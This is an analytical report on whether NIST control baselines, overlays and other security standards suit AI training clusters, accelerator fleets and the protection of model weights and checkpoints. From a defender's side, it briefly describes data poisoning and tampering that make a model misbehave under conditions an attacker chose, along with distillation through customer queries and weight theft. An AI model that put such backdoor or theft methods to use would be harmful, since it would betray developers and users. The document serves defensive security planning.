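# Security control baselines for AI training clusters, model weights and accelerator fleets

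## What a control baseline is and what a training cluster contains

A security control baseline is a standard set of protective measures that an organisation adapts to its own computer systems. Designing protections for each system from scratch is slow, and the results depend heavily on who does the work. The best-known baselines come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes security standards for federal computer systems outside national security.

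Companies train large AI models on clusters of thousands of accelerators (chips for AI arithmetic), linked by fast networks so that all of them can work on one model. A training run produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone with a copy can run the model. NIST wrote its baselines with general-purpose, networked systems in mind. People who work on AI security disagree about whether those baselines also suit a training cluster, and about what to do if they don't.

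### Controls, baselines and overlays

A control is one security measure, technical or organisational, such as encrypting stored files or vetting staff. NIST collects controls in a catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, and sorts them into 20 families, such as Access Control, Personnel Security and Supply Chain Risk Management. Federal agencies must use the catalogue, and NIST encourages private companies to use it too.

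Each control has a short code, and many have blanks for the organisation to fill in. This is the operative text of AU-4, "Audit Storage Capacity":

> Allocate audit record storage capacity to accommodate [Assignment: organization-defined audit record retention requirements].

Audit records are logs of who did what on which machine. The bracketed words in AU-4 mark a blank for the operator to fill in. If the operator writes "one year", that value becomes part of the control, and an assessor checks the log storage against it. AU-4 also has an optional enhancement, AU-4(1), under which the operator moves the logs to a separate system at an interval it chooses. Enhancements add function or strength to a control, and an organisation can't adopt one without also adopting the control it belongs to.

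The wording of AU-4 fits an office network, a fleet of laptops or ten thousand accelerators, because NIST states controls in abstract terms and leaves each organisation to decide how to meet them. The catalogue is therefore very general, but it does not specify much of the engineering.

No organisation applies the whole catalogue. NIST's companion volume, *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (Special Publication 800-53B, 2020), contains three ready-made selections, for low-impact, moderate-impact and high-impact systems. To choose among them, an organisation rates how much damage would follow from a loss of confidentiality (someone reads what they should not), integrity (someone alters what they should not) or availability (the system stops working). The highest of the three ratings determines the baseline. A cluster is therefore a high-impact system if disclosure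 of its weights would do grave damage, even if a week's outage would do its owner little harm.

The baselines grow quickly with impact. myctrl.tools, which hosts an online copy of the *NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5* catalogue, counts 149 controls and enhancements in the low baseline and 370 in the high one. Secureframe, a compliance vendor, counts 287 in the moderate baseline. NIST did not change the baselines when it updated the catalogue in August 2025.

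Even the high baseline leaves out much of the catalogue, including AC-3(2), dual authorization, which requires two people to approve a sensitive action. NIST also lists conditions that the baselines do not address, including insiders who abuse their access and advanced persistent threats, which are skilled and well-funded attackers who stay inside a network for a long time. An organisation that faces either one probably needs further controls from the catalogue and has to choose them itself. This matters for AI developers, who have reason to worry about theft by a rival state or a bribed employee.

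Tailoring a baseline means adding, dropping or adjusting its controls to fit a particular system. NIST expects an organisation to record its reason for dropping any control, and a responsible official has to approve it. Some reasons are easy to accept, such as the system lacking the technology a control refers to. NIST also allows an organisation to argue that a control would degrade the work the system exists to do, and the operators of a cluster built for speed can often make that argument.

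An organisation that can't apply a standard control but still needs the protection uses a compensating control, a different measure that provides comparable protection. In one of NIST's examples, an automatic screen lock could be dangerous on a machine running a real-time task, so better physical security around the machine can replace it. In another, a small office with too few people to divide sensitive duties can audit more often instead. The organisation has to explain why the original control was unsuitable and accept any remaining risk.

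An overlay is a published, reusable set of tailoring decisions for one kind of system, applied on top of a baseline. It spares thousands of organisations with similar equipment from repeating the same tailoring. NIST (2020) lists a public repository of overlays among the companion material to the baselines. Industrial control systems, the computers that run factories and power plants, have such an overlay, and its treatment of a single control illustrates what overlays do.

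SC-28, the control for protecting information at rest, usually means encrypting stored data. csf.tools' *SC-28*, an online copy of the entry, lists it in the moderate and high baselines but not the low one. The industrial overlay keeps it at the same two levels and adds that operators should encrypt only after verifying that encryption does not harm the equipment's performance. Where a device cannot support encryption, they may move the data to one that can as a compensating control.

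Supercomputers have an overlay too. NIST calls the field high-performance computing (HPC), and it is the closest older relative of AI training.

### The four zones of a training cluster

In July 2026 NIST published *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), the first public draft of Special Publication 800-239. It divides the computing environment into four zones: computing, data storage, access and management. The scheme comes from *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), which proposed it to give operators of very different supercomputers a common vocabulary for discussing security. The four zones apply to data centres that train models, those that serve finished models to customers, and sites that do both.

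Training happens in the computing zone. Each server there holds several accelerators, typically graphics processing units (GPUs) or custom chips such as Google's Tensor Processing Units. A run begins with random weights or weights from an earlier model. The accelerators process a batch of training data and calculate, for every weight, in which direction a small change would reduce the model's errors. They then pool these corrections, called gradients, over the network, update the weights, and start on the next batch.

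Training requires an enormous amount of traffic between chips. Guo and Tomlinson describe one kind of link that joins accelerators within a rack and another that joins servers across racks. Together these networks make up the cluster's fabric, which may have to connect tens of thousands of accelerators. During the run, the weights, gradients and current training data sit in high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers package with the accelerator to allow very fast reads and writes. In a large run, each accelerator commonly holds only a slice of the model, and the full set of weights is spread across the memory of many machines.

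Memory loses its contents when a machine fails. Guo and Tomlinson say hardware at this scale fails daily and sometimes hourly, and a single failed server can halt a run that has been going for weeks. Operators therefore save frequent checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and the training state from which the run can resume. To do this, they copy the model out of accelerator memory many times during a single run.

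Checkpoints go to the data storage zone. This zone also holds the processed data that the accelerators read and the raw training data, which is often kept in object storage, a cheap way to store vast numbers of files. Faster file systems spread over many servers handle the heavy reading and writing. In their description of supercomputers, Guo and colleagues assign a job's starting data, intermediate results (which would include checkpoints) and final results to this zone, where users can reach them during the job and after it ends. They also warn that on most such file systems the operating system of each connected machine enforces the access rules, so a rogue machine that manages to connect has complete control of everything stored there. The same risk applies to model weights stored this way.

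Researchers and administrators log in to the cluster through the access zone, where dedicated transfer servers also move data in and out. In a data centre that also serves models, this zone usually contains a gateway that receives customers' requests and passes them to the right servers. Weights do not need to be stored in the access zone, but a finished model being sent to another site would normally pass through it. Guo and Tomlinson note that some high-security data centres may cap the rate at which data can enter or leave the zone.

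Administrators run the cluster from the management zone. It contains the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines, the systems that handle user identities and configuration, and the logging and monitoring that a security team watches. A separate network connects it to each server's baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer on the motherboard that works independently of the main operating system. An administrator can use the BMC to restart the server, change how it boots and install new firmware, the low-level software built into hardware. The management zone matters because it gives control over the machines that hold the weights, although a training run has no reason to put weights in the zone itself.

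The four zones exclude the building, the power and cooling equipment, the supply chain and the staff, which Guo and Tomlinson leave to a parallel effort. A burglar, a tampered chip or a corrupt technician could each compromise even a well-run computing environment. Their draft also covers threats and recommendations, which are the starting point for an AI overlay.

### What there is to protect

The weights come first because they are the finished product of the training run and are enough to operate the model. A checkpoint is nearly as useful to a thief because it contains the weights at the time it was saved and the information needed to continue training. A checkpoint from late in a run is therefore an almost complete model that the thief can develop further.

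The training code and related know-how can help a competitor build a model, though they do not contain one. Some of the know-how exists only in the heads of staff, so file permissions cannot protect it. Training data is costly to collect and prepare, and some of it may be personal or confidential. Accelerators are valuable as equipment and as computing time, and all the other assets listed depend on them to behave as specified.

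These assets can be harmed in three ways, which match the three ratings that decide a NIST baseline. Theft is a loss of confidentiality. Someone copies the weights, code or data, and the owner may not notice because the original is still there. A competitor can also train a model to imitate another by using its outputs, a method known as distillation, without copying any files. Tampering is a loss of integrity. An attacker might poison the training data, alter the weights or modify firmware, and the resulting model might perform worse, or might misbehave only under conditions the attacker has chosen. Loss of service is a loss of availability, and can result from an attack on the computers or on the power and cooling that keep them running.

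Much of the debate is about theft of model weights, which are far larger than ordinary secrets. The cryptographic key a company uses to sign its software may be only 32 bytes long. A model with a trillion weights, at 16 bits per weight, takes up two terabytes, or about sixty billion times as much. A key fits on a slip of paper, but copying two terabytes takes time and produces traffic that a defender might detect.

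Weights must also be readable while in use, and SC-28 applies only to information at rest. Accelerators continually read and change the weights during a training run, and they read them again to produce each new piece of text when serving a finished model. Encrypting the storage zone therefore protects checkpoints on disk but not the copy in memory. Confidential computing is designed to protect that copy by processing data inside a hardware-isolated area that even the machine's operator cannot read. How much a cluster owner can rely on it depends on how trustworthy the hardware is.

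The last unusual feature of model weights is the number of copies. A company can keep a signing key inside one tamper-resistant device that uses the key and never releases it, but ordinary work with weights requires copying them. Each checkpoint is a copy, researchers need copies to test the model, and every group of servers that answers customers needs a full set. Some companies now also spread one training run over several data centres, which sends model updates over long-distance links. A defender has to guard all of these places because a thief can target the least protected one.

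### The question and four answers to it

There are four main views on which controls suit the machines that train frontier AI models, the resulting weights and the accelerators the models run on, and on whether general IT standards need a specialised version for these systems, as they did for industrial control systems.

Some hold that existing general standards are enough, since they already contain the necessary controls and the shortfall is in applying them. Others think the general standards are the right foundation but need an overlay, because AI clusters differ from ordinary IT in ways that each operator would otherwise have to work out alone. A third group wants purpose-built security levels for frontier weights, each defined by the strongest attacker its defences could plausibly stop, as in the five-step scale (SL1 to SL5) from RAND, an American research institute. A fourth group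 argues that heavy protection of weights would prevent too little harm to justify the money and the slower research.

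## The view that existing general standards are enough

People who hold this view point out that intruders usually log in with a stolen password, exploit a flaw that the owner never patched, or use an account with far more access than its holder needs. Suppose a thief steals a researcher's password, logs in through a cluster's access zone, finds that every researcher can read every checkpoint, and copies one out. NIST's catalogue already has a control against each step. Multi-factor authentication (part of IA-2) means that the password alone is not enough. Least privilege (AC-6) limits each account to what its holder's job requires, and boundary protection (SC-7) monitors and restricts traffic at the edge of the system. All three are in the high baseline, so a developer who lost a checkpoint this way would have failed to apply an existing standard.

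On this view, the catalogue also covers the less familiar parts of a cluster. A checkpoint is information at rest, which SC-28 covers. Accelerator firmware is firmware, and SI-7 covers detecting unauthorised changes to it. Where a cluster needs stricter requirements than an office, the operator can fill in the blanks in the controls with stricter values.

Staying with the existing standards also has practical advantages. Auditors and security staff already know these standards, and would have to gather much of the same evidence again in a different format for a new one. If the new standard named today's accelerators and network links, its writers would also have to revise it with each generation of hardware, whereas an abstract control such as AU-4 can stay as it is.

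The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, offers some support for this view. In *Securing the age of AI*, Powell interviews the NCSC's technical director for the security of AI research and describes AI as often speeding up familiar attacks and amplifying old weaknesses. But the interview is about public services and national infrastructure, and the owner of a frontier model may attract a different kind of attacker.

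### Who holds the view, and in what form

The organisations that come closest to this strong form of the argument in print do not go as far. When NIST asked for comments on adapting its Cybersecurity Framework to AI, some replies urged it to extend existing frameworks. The slides from NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2025) summarise this advice as "Don't re-invent wheel". Asking for an extension still implies that the existing frameworks lack something.

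In *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, a RAND guide covering all types of AI systems, Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026) take a similar position. They align their advice with established standards and leave compliance frameworks in place. Joint government guidelines published by the Australian Signals Directorate (2023) draw on existing rules for secure software but warn that AI systems also have novel vulnerabilities.

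US policy has moved away from the strong form of this view. According to NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026), the federal AI Action Plan calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. However, the recommendations in NIST's draft on AI data centres draw on the agency's other work, according to a law firm's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026).

### What the general standards require and who checks them

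Some standards are control-based, which means an assessor checks whether particular measures are present and working. Others are outcome-based. They specify a result, such as keeping unauthorised people away from sensitive data, and the organisation has to show that its own mix of measures achieves it.

FedRAMP High is a control-based standard. FedRAMP is the US government's programme for approving cloud services for federal use, and its High level covers unclassified data whose loss could do severe or catastrophic harm. The Revision 5 baseline adds to NIST's high baseline, for a total of 410 controls and enhancements. An independent assessor tests them, a federal agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the provider must then keep reporting on its vulnerabilities.

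ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for running a security programme. An organisation chooses which part of its business the programme covers, assesses the risks there and decides how to treat them. It then compares its choices with a reference list of 93 controls and gives a reason for each one it includes or leaves out. These management steps are compulsory, but the organisation has a good deal of freedom over which controls it adopts. An accredited certification body audits the programme, returns every year for a smaller audit, and repeats the full audit every three years.

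SOC 2 comes from the American accounting profession. A company describes a system and its chosen controls, and an independent accountant judges them against published criteria. The security criteria are compulsory, and the company can add those for availability, confidentiality, processing integrity or privacy. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on the design of the controls on one date. For a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. Customers receive a detailed report instead of a certificate, often under a confidentiality agreement.

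The NIST Cybersecurity Framework is a voluntary set of outcomes grouped under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. NIST does not certify organisations against it, and they normally compare their current position with targets they set themselves. One outcome in version 2.0 is the protection of data in use, which would cover weights in accelerator memory, whereas SC-28 does not. Defenders of general standards can fairly cite this outcome, but it leaves the engineering, which is the difficult part, to the operator. NIST is now writing an AI profile, a version of the framework that selects and prioritises outcomes for that use. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, summarises a January 2026 discussion of a preliminary draft.

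The NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF) is also outcome-based. It has four objectives: managing security risk, protecting against attack, detecting security events, and limiting the impact of incidents. For each objective, the NCSC lists outcomes, along with indicators of good practice that help an assessor judge each outcome. A profile sets the grade an organisation should reach on each outcome. The UK government's *Introduction to the CAF* gives the grades as "not achieved", "achieved" and, for some outcomes, "partly achieved".

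The NCSC is not a regulator, and its *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0* advises regulated organisations to ask their own regulator whether to use the CAF. The previous version, *Cyber Assessment Framework v3.2*, allows an organisation to assess itself or bring in an independent body. In central government, a department assesses a critical system itself, and an independent reviewer then checks the result. The UK government's *Independent Assurance Review Report* (2026), a 55-page sample for an invented ministry, would give a reader much more information than a certificate could, because it includes good practice, areas for improvement, and a full table of risks and recommendations.

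The latest revision of the CAF suggests that the owners of a general standard can add new threats without starting again. NCC Group's *Introducing the Cyber Assessment Framework 4* dates this version to August 2025 and says that it kept the core structure but widened the range of threats to consider, which now runs from state surveillance to the exploitation of AI-powered decision-making. NCC Group is a security company with an interest in the framework's success.

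### What AI companies already hold

Frontier developers already use these schemes. By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were both telling customers they had SOC 2 Type 2 reports and ISO 27001 certification. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which rent computing to much of the AI industry, had FedRAMP High authorisation for some of their cloud services.

Each scheme applies only to a defined system. A SOC 2 report on the service that answers customers' requests may contain little about the cluster that trained the model. FedRAMP authorisation for a government cloud region does not extend to a training site elsewhere, even if the same company owns both. Anyone relying on these credentials to judge whether model weights are secure would need to check that the scope includes every place that holds a copy.

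### The Cyber Assessment Framework on a national AI supercomputer

The University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI, a national machine with about 5,000 Nvidia Grace-Hopper processors. Its users range from businesses to researchers who train models on health-service data, according to the university's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. The machine also had to support the UK's AI Safety Institute, and that work required it to meet the CAF. The DRI Cybersecurity Workshop's *NCSC CAF Experiences* (2025) session included Isambard-AI, and NIST's (2026) programme for its July workshop lists a talk by Tom Green of Bristol on adopting the framework for a "leadership class AI supercomputer".

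Much of the machine's security design is ordinary good practice. *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity* (Williams and Alam, 2024) described it while the team was still preparing the service. Researchers join an approved project, log in with their home institution's identity and a second factor, and receive a short-lived certificate. Administrators use a completely separate route and have only the permissions their role needs. Logs go to an off-site security centre. The team developed its policies from documents that earlier UK supercomputers and the national research network already used.

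The case is weak evidence about protecting frontier model weights. The same slides list hardware, suppliers' software and vendor-specific configuration as assets, but not model weights, and the threats they list include unauthorised use and interruptions to service. Bristol was protecting a service shared by many research teams, which is a different job from guarding one extremely valuable model. The team also still had compliance, incident response and penetration testing work to do.

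Some parts of the CAF fit research computing less well. Crooks and Hamilton (2026), who are planning security across the UK's research computers, point out in *NFCS Cybersecurity Roadmap Development* that the CAF assesses one organisation, while several will run the combined service. Isambard-AI already has some of this problem, since it relies on other institutions to identify its users and on Amazon's cloud to manage administrators' accounts. Crooks and Hamilton add that research differs from conventional office IT and may need a custom CAF profile or an overlay. This is still a question for their workshops rather than a finding, but it came from people trying to use a general framework.

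Other supercomputer operators report mixed results with standard tools. *Pragmatic Security Audits* describes a method that uses industry-standard scanners to find flaws in a supercomputer with several security zones, then ranks the flaws by risk. But Jisc's *Beyond certification* reports that managers at a centre in Northern Ireland could not use common anti-virus tools and that recognised certifications did not apply. They turned to a security assessment instead.

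### The AI Controls Matrix

The AI Controls Matrix, from the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, is the smallest extension of general practice. It keeps the wording of its controls general and adds guidance for each kind of company. *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), released in June, is for companies that develop and train models and covers 18 domains, from audit to the management of staff devices.

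Control A&A-02, which is typical, requires an independent assessment at least once a year, and a bank could adopt it unchanged. Under the guidance, model developers should also hire assessors who understand AI, include adversarial testing where it applies, and repeat the assessment after significant changes. The guidance also refers them to ISO 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. Under A&A-05, companies should keep evidence that connects each deployed system to its model version and training data, which could help an investigator who suspects tampering.

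A company that already has an audit programme could adopt this fairly easily, but the additions cover little about theft. In its guidance on risk-based audits, the alliance tells model developers to concentrate on training data quality, bias, robustness and ethical compliance. It lists data breaches as a risk for all providers, but the audit guidance does not cover how to protect a checkpoint from a capable thief.

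### What a certificate leaves open

Critics reply that certification shows only that a process exists, so a certified developer could still be vulnerable to a given attacker. A developer could assess the risk of theft by a foreign intelligence service, decide that preventing it would cost too much, record that its managers accept the risk, and still pass an ISO 27001 audit. A SOC 2 auditor could find that every control worked as described, even if they would stop a careless employee but not a bribed one.

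The CAF comes closer to addressing this, because the British government built its profiles by modelling likely attacks on its own organisations. But the government accepts that under the baseline profile an organisation may detect an attack late, and may learn of a sophisticated one only from a third party. Late detection may be tolerable for a service that staff can restore, but it is much worse for weights, since the owner cannot take back a copy. An enhanced profile exists for systems under higher threat, but both profiles require a login, so the public cannot check which attacks they are meant to stop.

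Defenders can answer that developers are free to do more than the standards require. The NIST catalogue includes penetration testing and dual authorization, and even the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), which argues for an overlay, calls many existing controls foundational. This is a good answer to the charge that the catalogues lack useful controls, but a weaker one to concerns about who chooses them. Two developers can hold the same certificate but protect their weights very differently, and a customer or government could not tell them apart by their certificates.

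## The view that general standards need an overlay for AI clusters

People who want an overlay mostly accept that NIST's catalogue contains good controls, but they want a published account of what those controls mean for a network of ten thousand accelerators, which would also give outsiders a common basis for judging developers. NIST's overlays for industrial control systems and supercomputers show what such an account might look like.

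### The precedent in industrial control

The industrial overlay is an appendix to NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Operational technology means computers that monitor or change something physical, such as a production line, a pipeline or a building's ventilation. The general baselines suit an office, where a locked screen delays an employee by a few seconds. In a control room, an operator who has to log in again while pressure is rising in a tank may act too late.

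| Control | General baselines | Industrial overlay |
|---|---|---|
| AC-7, failed logons | After a set number of wrong passwords, the system locks the account or delays the next attempt | On machines in continuous use, staff can log each failure and raise an alarm instead. The limit still applies to other accounts |
| AC-11, device lock | The screen locks after a set period without activity | Where someone may have to act at once, the screen can stay unlocked in a room that only authorised staff can enter |
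| AC-17(9), cutting off remote access | In none of the three baselines | In all three |

For AC-7 and AC-11, NIST keeps the machine available to whoever is on shift and relies on an alarm or a locked door instead of locking the machine. NIST made the baseline stricter by adding AC-17(9), because more of these systems can now be reached from outside and staff may need to cut the connection to keep a plant safe. At the moderate and high levels, it also added AC-17(10), which covers checking that a remote command is genuine, since a forged one could injure or kill someone. AU-4(1), which covers moving logs to a separate system, is in all three industrial baselines but none of the general ones.

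An operator that uses a compensating control must still achieve the original control's purpose, so NIST does not regard it as a waiver. The overlay is therefore more than a list of exemptions. The team that wrote it also suggested it could serve as a model for others.

### How far the analogy holds

Like factory operators, who can't stop a line whenever a supplier releases a patch, AI developers have reason to avoid interrupting a training run that has weeks to go. Security software can also slow training. Accelerators pool their gradients before each update, so all of them wait for the slowest, and a scanner that delays one server may delay thousands of others.

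But an interruption is much less dangerous in a cluster than in a control system, which can hurt people if it stops at the wrong moment. A stopped training run only wastes time and money. Guo and Tomlinson's draft on AI data centres also describes ways to make such stops less disruptive. In one, called dynamic replay, the surviving servers recompute only the part of a training step that a failed server lost, so the run does not have to go back to its last checkpoint. An operator who can lose a server with so little disruption could probably take servers out for patching a few at a time. If so, the argument that a cluster is too busy to patch will get weaker as the engineering improves.

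Confidentiality is a bigger difference. The industrial overlay puts safety and availability first, and they can override encryption. In a cluster, theft of the weights may be the worst outcome. Some of the substitute controls in the industrial overlay would also work less well in a cluster. A locked door protects an unlocked screen from a passer-by, but it would not stop a remote attacker or an employee with a key.

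The hardware differs too. Industrial devices are often too limited to support modern encryption, so NIST suggests adding separate equipment to do the encrypting. Guo and Tomlinson describe the opposite problem among AI developers, who often adopt new AI hardware and software before anyone has developed security procedures for them. An exemption that made sense for one generation of accelerators might be unnecessary two years later, because the next generation has the missing capability. An AI overlay would need some way for exemptions to expire, or operators could keep claiming them long after the reason had gone.

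With an overlay, assessors, customers and governments could hold all companies that train frontier models to the same published decisions. This is a better argument for an overlay than saving repeated work, because only a handful of companies train these models and the savings would be small.

### The overlay for supercomputers

NIST published the final version of its high-performance computing overlay, Special Publication 800-234, in May 2026. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026), who include staff from NASA, several national laboratories and the US military's supercomputing programme, started from the moderate baseline and tailored 60 controls. The public draft, *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), has the same baseline and number of tailored controls, and gives the reasons for each change.

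The draft takes the 287 controls and enhancements of the moderate baseline and adds AC-10, which limits how many sessions a user can have open at once. Of these 288 items, 228 needed no comment. Defenders of the general standards can cite this as evidence, since almost four-fifths of a baseline for office systems carried over unchanged to supercomputers. The other 60 have notes written for supercomputers, and an operator may have to apply the same control differently in each of the four zones. Several of these notes would be very important in a cluster that holds frontier weights.

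**Logging (AU-2).** When thousands of servers work on one job, many of them record the same event, and the volume of records can slow the machine. The draft allows operators to remove duplicates and, where the risk is tolerable, to record fewer kinds of event. It gives the management zone the highest priority for detailed logs, followed in order by the access, storage and computing zones. Guo and colleagues warn that cutting logs of privileged actions may be riskier than cutting others.

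This order makes sense for a shared scientific machine, where an intruder with administrator privileges is close to the worst case. It suits an AI developer less well, because checkpoints sit in the storage zone and live weights in the computing zone, the two lowest-priority zones. A theft might still show up in the access zone as the file leaves. But if the thief is an insider, investigators will want to know who opened which checkpoint, and that record would come from the storage zone.

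**Scanning (RA-5, SI-3 and SI-7).** Operators normally scan every machine for known flaws. A supercomputer may have thousands of identical servers, and the draft says scanning one of them may be enough. If the servers have no disks and all start from the same stored image, the operator can scan that image once. This is a sensible way to find flaws in their shared software, but it would miss anything an attacker had changed on a single server.

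The draft also accepts that periodic malware scans and regular integrity checks for unauthorised changes are often infeasible on a large file system. It limits the integrity control, SI-7, to system software, firmware and system information, and excludes files that users manage. A checkpoint from a researcher's training job would presumably count as user-managed. An AI developer could therefore follow the draft exactly and leave checkpoints unchecked, although an altered checkpoint could corrupt everything trained from it.

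**Patching (SI-2).** This control leaves blank the deadline for installing a security fix. Supercomputer operators often have to wait for the vendor's update and for matching updates to other software. Jobs can also run longer than the deadline, and the draft says only that such cases require "special handling". Elsewhere it mentions rolling upgrades, in which the machine's scheduler updates servers in turn. A training run can last months, so an AI overlay would need to be more specific about how long a known flaw may go unpatched.

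**Sessions (AC-2(5), AC-12 and IA-11).** Office systems log people out when they stop typing. A supercomputer user may stop typing because a job is waiting for other servers to finish, and an automatic logout could leave that job hanging. The draft's solution is to run the job in a tool such as tmux, which keeps processes running after the user disconnects, so the system can end the session without ending the job.

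Re-authentication, which makes users prove their identity again after a set time, causes similar trouble, and operators often set the interval to infinity, according to the draft. A screen lock on the user's computer can offset some of the risk. Administrators in the management zone still have to re-authenticate at the normal interval. For everyone else, a stolen session could stay useful for a long time, which is more concerning if the session can reach model weights.

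**Encryption in transit (SC-8).** Traffic that crosses the supercomputer's outer boundary needs encryption as usual. The draft says encryption may not be practical yet inside that boundary, and suggests private networks with no route to the outside as a compensating control. Guo and colleagues expect that internal encryption may become feasible as hardware and software improve, so the exemption ought to have an expiry date.

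The draft justifies most of these changes by their effect on performance but doesn't measure how much any control slows a machine. It also has little about accelerators. Its group on shared accelerators contains only one control, SC-4, under which operators should clear a user's data from the accelerator before the next user gets it.

The draft's advice on backups is the clearest sign that it was written with scientific computing in mind. It says full backups may cost too much, partly because intermediate results change often and "have little innate value". That is usually true of a weather simulation, but the intermediate results of a training run are checkpoints, which may be among the most valuable files the company owns.

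### Where AI clusters differ from supercomputers

Two documents from 2026 cover what existing standards miss. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, surveyed the most widely used standards for assumptions that fail in a data centre that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. It found six gaps, which concern network traffic, the management plane, hardware and its suppliers, checkpoints, detection and response, and physical security. Guo and Tomlinson compared AI data centres, including ones that serve customers, with supercomputers and listed 14 threats and challenges.

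The most technical gap is in network traffic. Companies usually inspect data entering or leaving a building and divide the internal network into segments with checks between them. In a training cluster, most traffic by far runs between machines inside the fabric. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that this makes segments and inspection much less useful, and that accelerator fabrics have no points where a defender could inspect or block traffic. Part of the reason is remote direct memory access, which speeds up training by letting one machine read and write another's memory without going through the other's operating system, where security software usually runs.

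The general standards have a boundary control, SC-7, but it assumes there is a point where traffic can be inspected. An overlay can tell operators to protect the edges of the fabric more heavily, but no one sells a device that could do the inspection. The Foundation hopes that identifying this gap will encourage someone to develop one.

A single break-in to the management plane, the systems through which operators configure and restart the machines, can spread across the whole cluster. The Foundation wants operators to treat the management plane as "Tier-0", a term for the systems that control all the others and so need the most protection. That means isolating the management network, restricting who can reach each server's baseboard management controller, and vetting the companies that supply firmware. NIST's catalogue already has controls for most of this, and an overlay would make them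 expected rather than optional.

Guo and Tomlinson reach a similar conclusion about firmware. They rank tampering with it among the most significant threats because it can survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk. Buyers have limited power to demand more secure firmware. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that their negotiating position is weaker because only a few companies make the main AI components.

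The Foundation says existing standards do not adequately cover checkpoint integrity and access. It wants developers to name weights, checkpoints and training runs as critical assets, and to treat the systems that store checkpoints as highly privileged. Operators can already do this, but a general approach can easily classify checkpoints as temporary data, as the supercomputer overlay shows.

Detection is hard because monitoring tools made for office networks may not keep up with the traffic. The supercomputer draft's partial solution is for operators to inspect a copy of the traffic instead of the original. This protects performance, but operators may discover a theft only after the data has gone. Responding is also hard because isolating a suspicious server could stop a training run that costs a great deal each day, so a security team may hesitate. The Foundation recommends that developers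 agree in advance on how to respond to weight theft, checkpoint poisoning and training sabotage.

Silent data corruption is another complication, which Guo and Tomlinson raise as a separate threat. Some defective chips pass the manufacturer's tests and then produce wrong answers without reporting an error. A team that finds strange values in a model would have to consider both a defective chip and an attacker as possible causes.

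The Foundation's last gap is physical. Electronic equipment gives off signals that a skilled attacker nearby might be able to read, and data-centre standards rarely cover this risk outside classified sites. NIST's catalogue has a control for such emissions, PE-19, but none of the three baselines includes it. An overlay could add it, as the industrial overlay added AC-17(9).

Several of Guo and Tomlinson's concerns come from serving customers, which most supercomputers don't do. The access zone now has a gateway open to large numbers of requests, and an attacker can try to distil a model by sending it queries that look legitimate. When a cloud company runs someone else's model for many clients, all three parties have reason to distrust one another. The clients want their data kept private, the model's owner wants to protect the weights, and the cloud company has to guard against harmful code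 from either. Guo and colleagues had already suggested in the supercomputer draft that a machine with many tenants might need its own overlay.

Training across several sites also undermines one of the supercomputer overlay's compromises. An operator might leave internal traffic unencrypted because it stays on a private network inside one building, but that reason no longer holds when the traffic runs for hundreds of kilometres through cables that someone could tap. Guo and Tomlinson list interception on these links as a threat. An AI overlay would probably have to require encryption between sites, even if it did not require it for the fabric inside each building.

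### What the NIST draft recommends

Guo and Tomlinson recommend that operators strengthen the access zone, monitor and log more, combine zero trust with hardware security, require human approval for critical actions, make training fault-tolerant, and build security and its verification into data centres from the start.

Some of these would change what operators do. Human approval before a model goes into production resembles AC-3(2), the dual authorization control. Verification by design means building in continuous tests and compliance reports. These would tell a customer or regulator more than a certificate does, because they would show how a site is doing now and not only on the day an auditor visited.

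Zero trust is harder to reconcile with the earlier work. Under zero trust, no user, device or program gets access merely for being inside the network, and each has to keep proving its identity. The supercomputer draft allows nearly the opposite. Users need a second factor to get in, but later connections between servers don't require one, and the re-authentication interval may be infinite. Guo and Tomlinson expect hardware security to help operators balance protection against speed, but they do not explain which of the older compromises operators should drop.

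The draft is also far from an overlay. Its recommendations do not name controls from the catalogue, set values for their blanks or say which of the three baselines to start from, so an assessor could not use it to pass or fail a site. Guo and Tomlinson present it as groundwork for later guidelines and say that established standards and best practices for AI data centre security are lacking. They published the draft on 27 July 2026, and NIST took comments until 25 September.

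### NIST's overlays for AI systems

NIST has a separate project that sounds as if it would fill this gap. It began in 2025 as Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) and is now called COSIS. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* explains that the name changed because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The new name does not mean that NIST has turned to more advanced systems.

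The project has five proposed use cases:

- an organisation that adapts or uses a generative model, such as a chat assistant;
- an organisation that uses or fine-tunes a predictive model, which might score loan applications or detect faults;
- an organisation that uses a single AI agent;
- an organisation that uses several agents together;
- a developer of AI systems.

Four of NIST's five cases are for organisations that use AI, and none is for the operator of a training cluster. NIST defined the cases by what people do with a model, because most organisations that need help with AI security will never train a large one. A bank with a chat assistant has to think about confidential data in prompts and about who can change the assistant's settings. It has no cluster fabric to protect and may never deal with a baseboard management controller.

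NIST's overlay for developers comes closest to an overlay for AI clusters. NIST lists training data, model weights and configuration settings among the components that the series will address, so this overlay could include controls on who may copy weights. It will also draw on NIST publications about secure software development, the misuse of powerful models, and attacks such as data poisoning. Those publications mainly cover how people build and attack models, and only partly cover the hardware they run on. NIST has progressed gradually, releasing a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI in January 2026.

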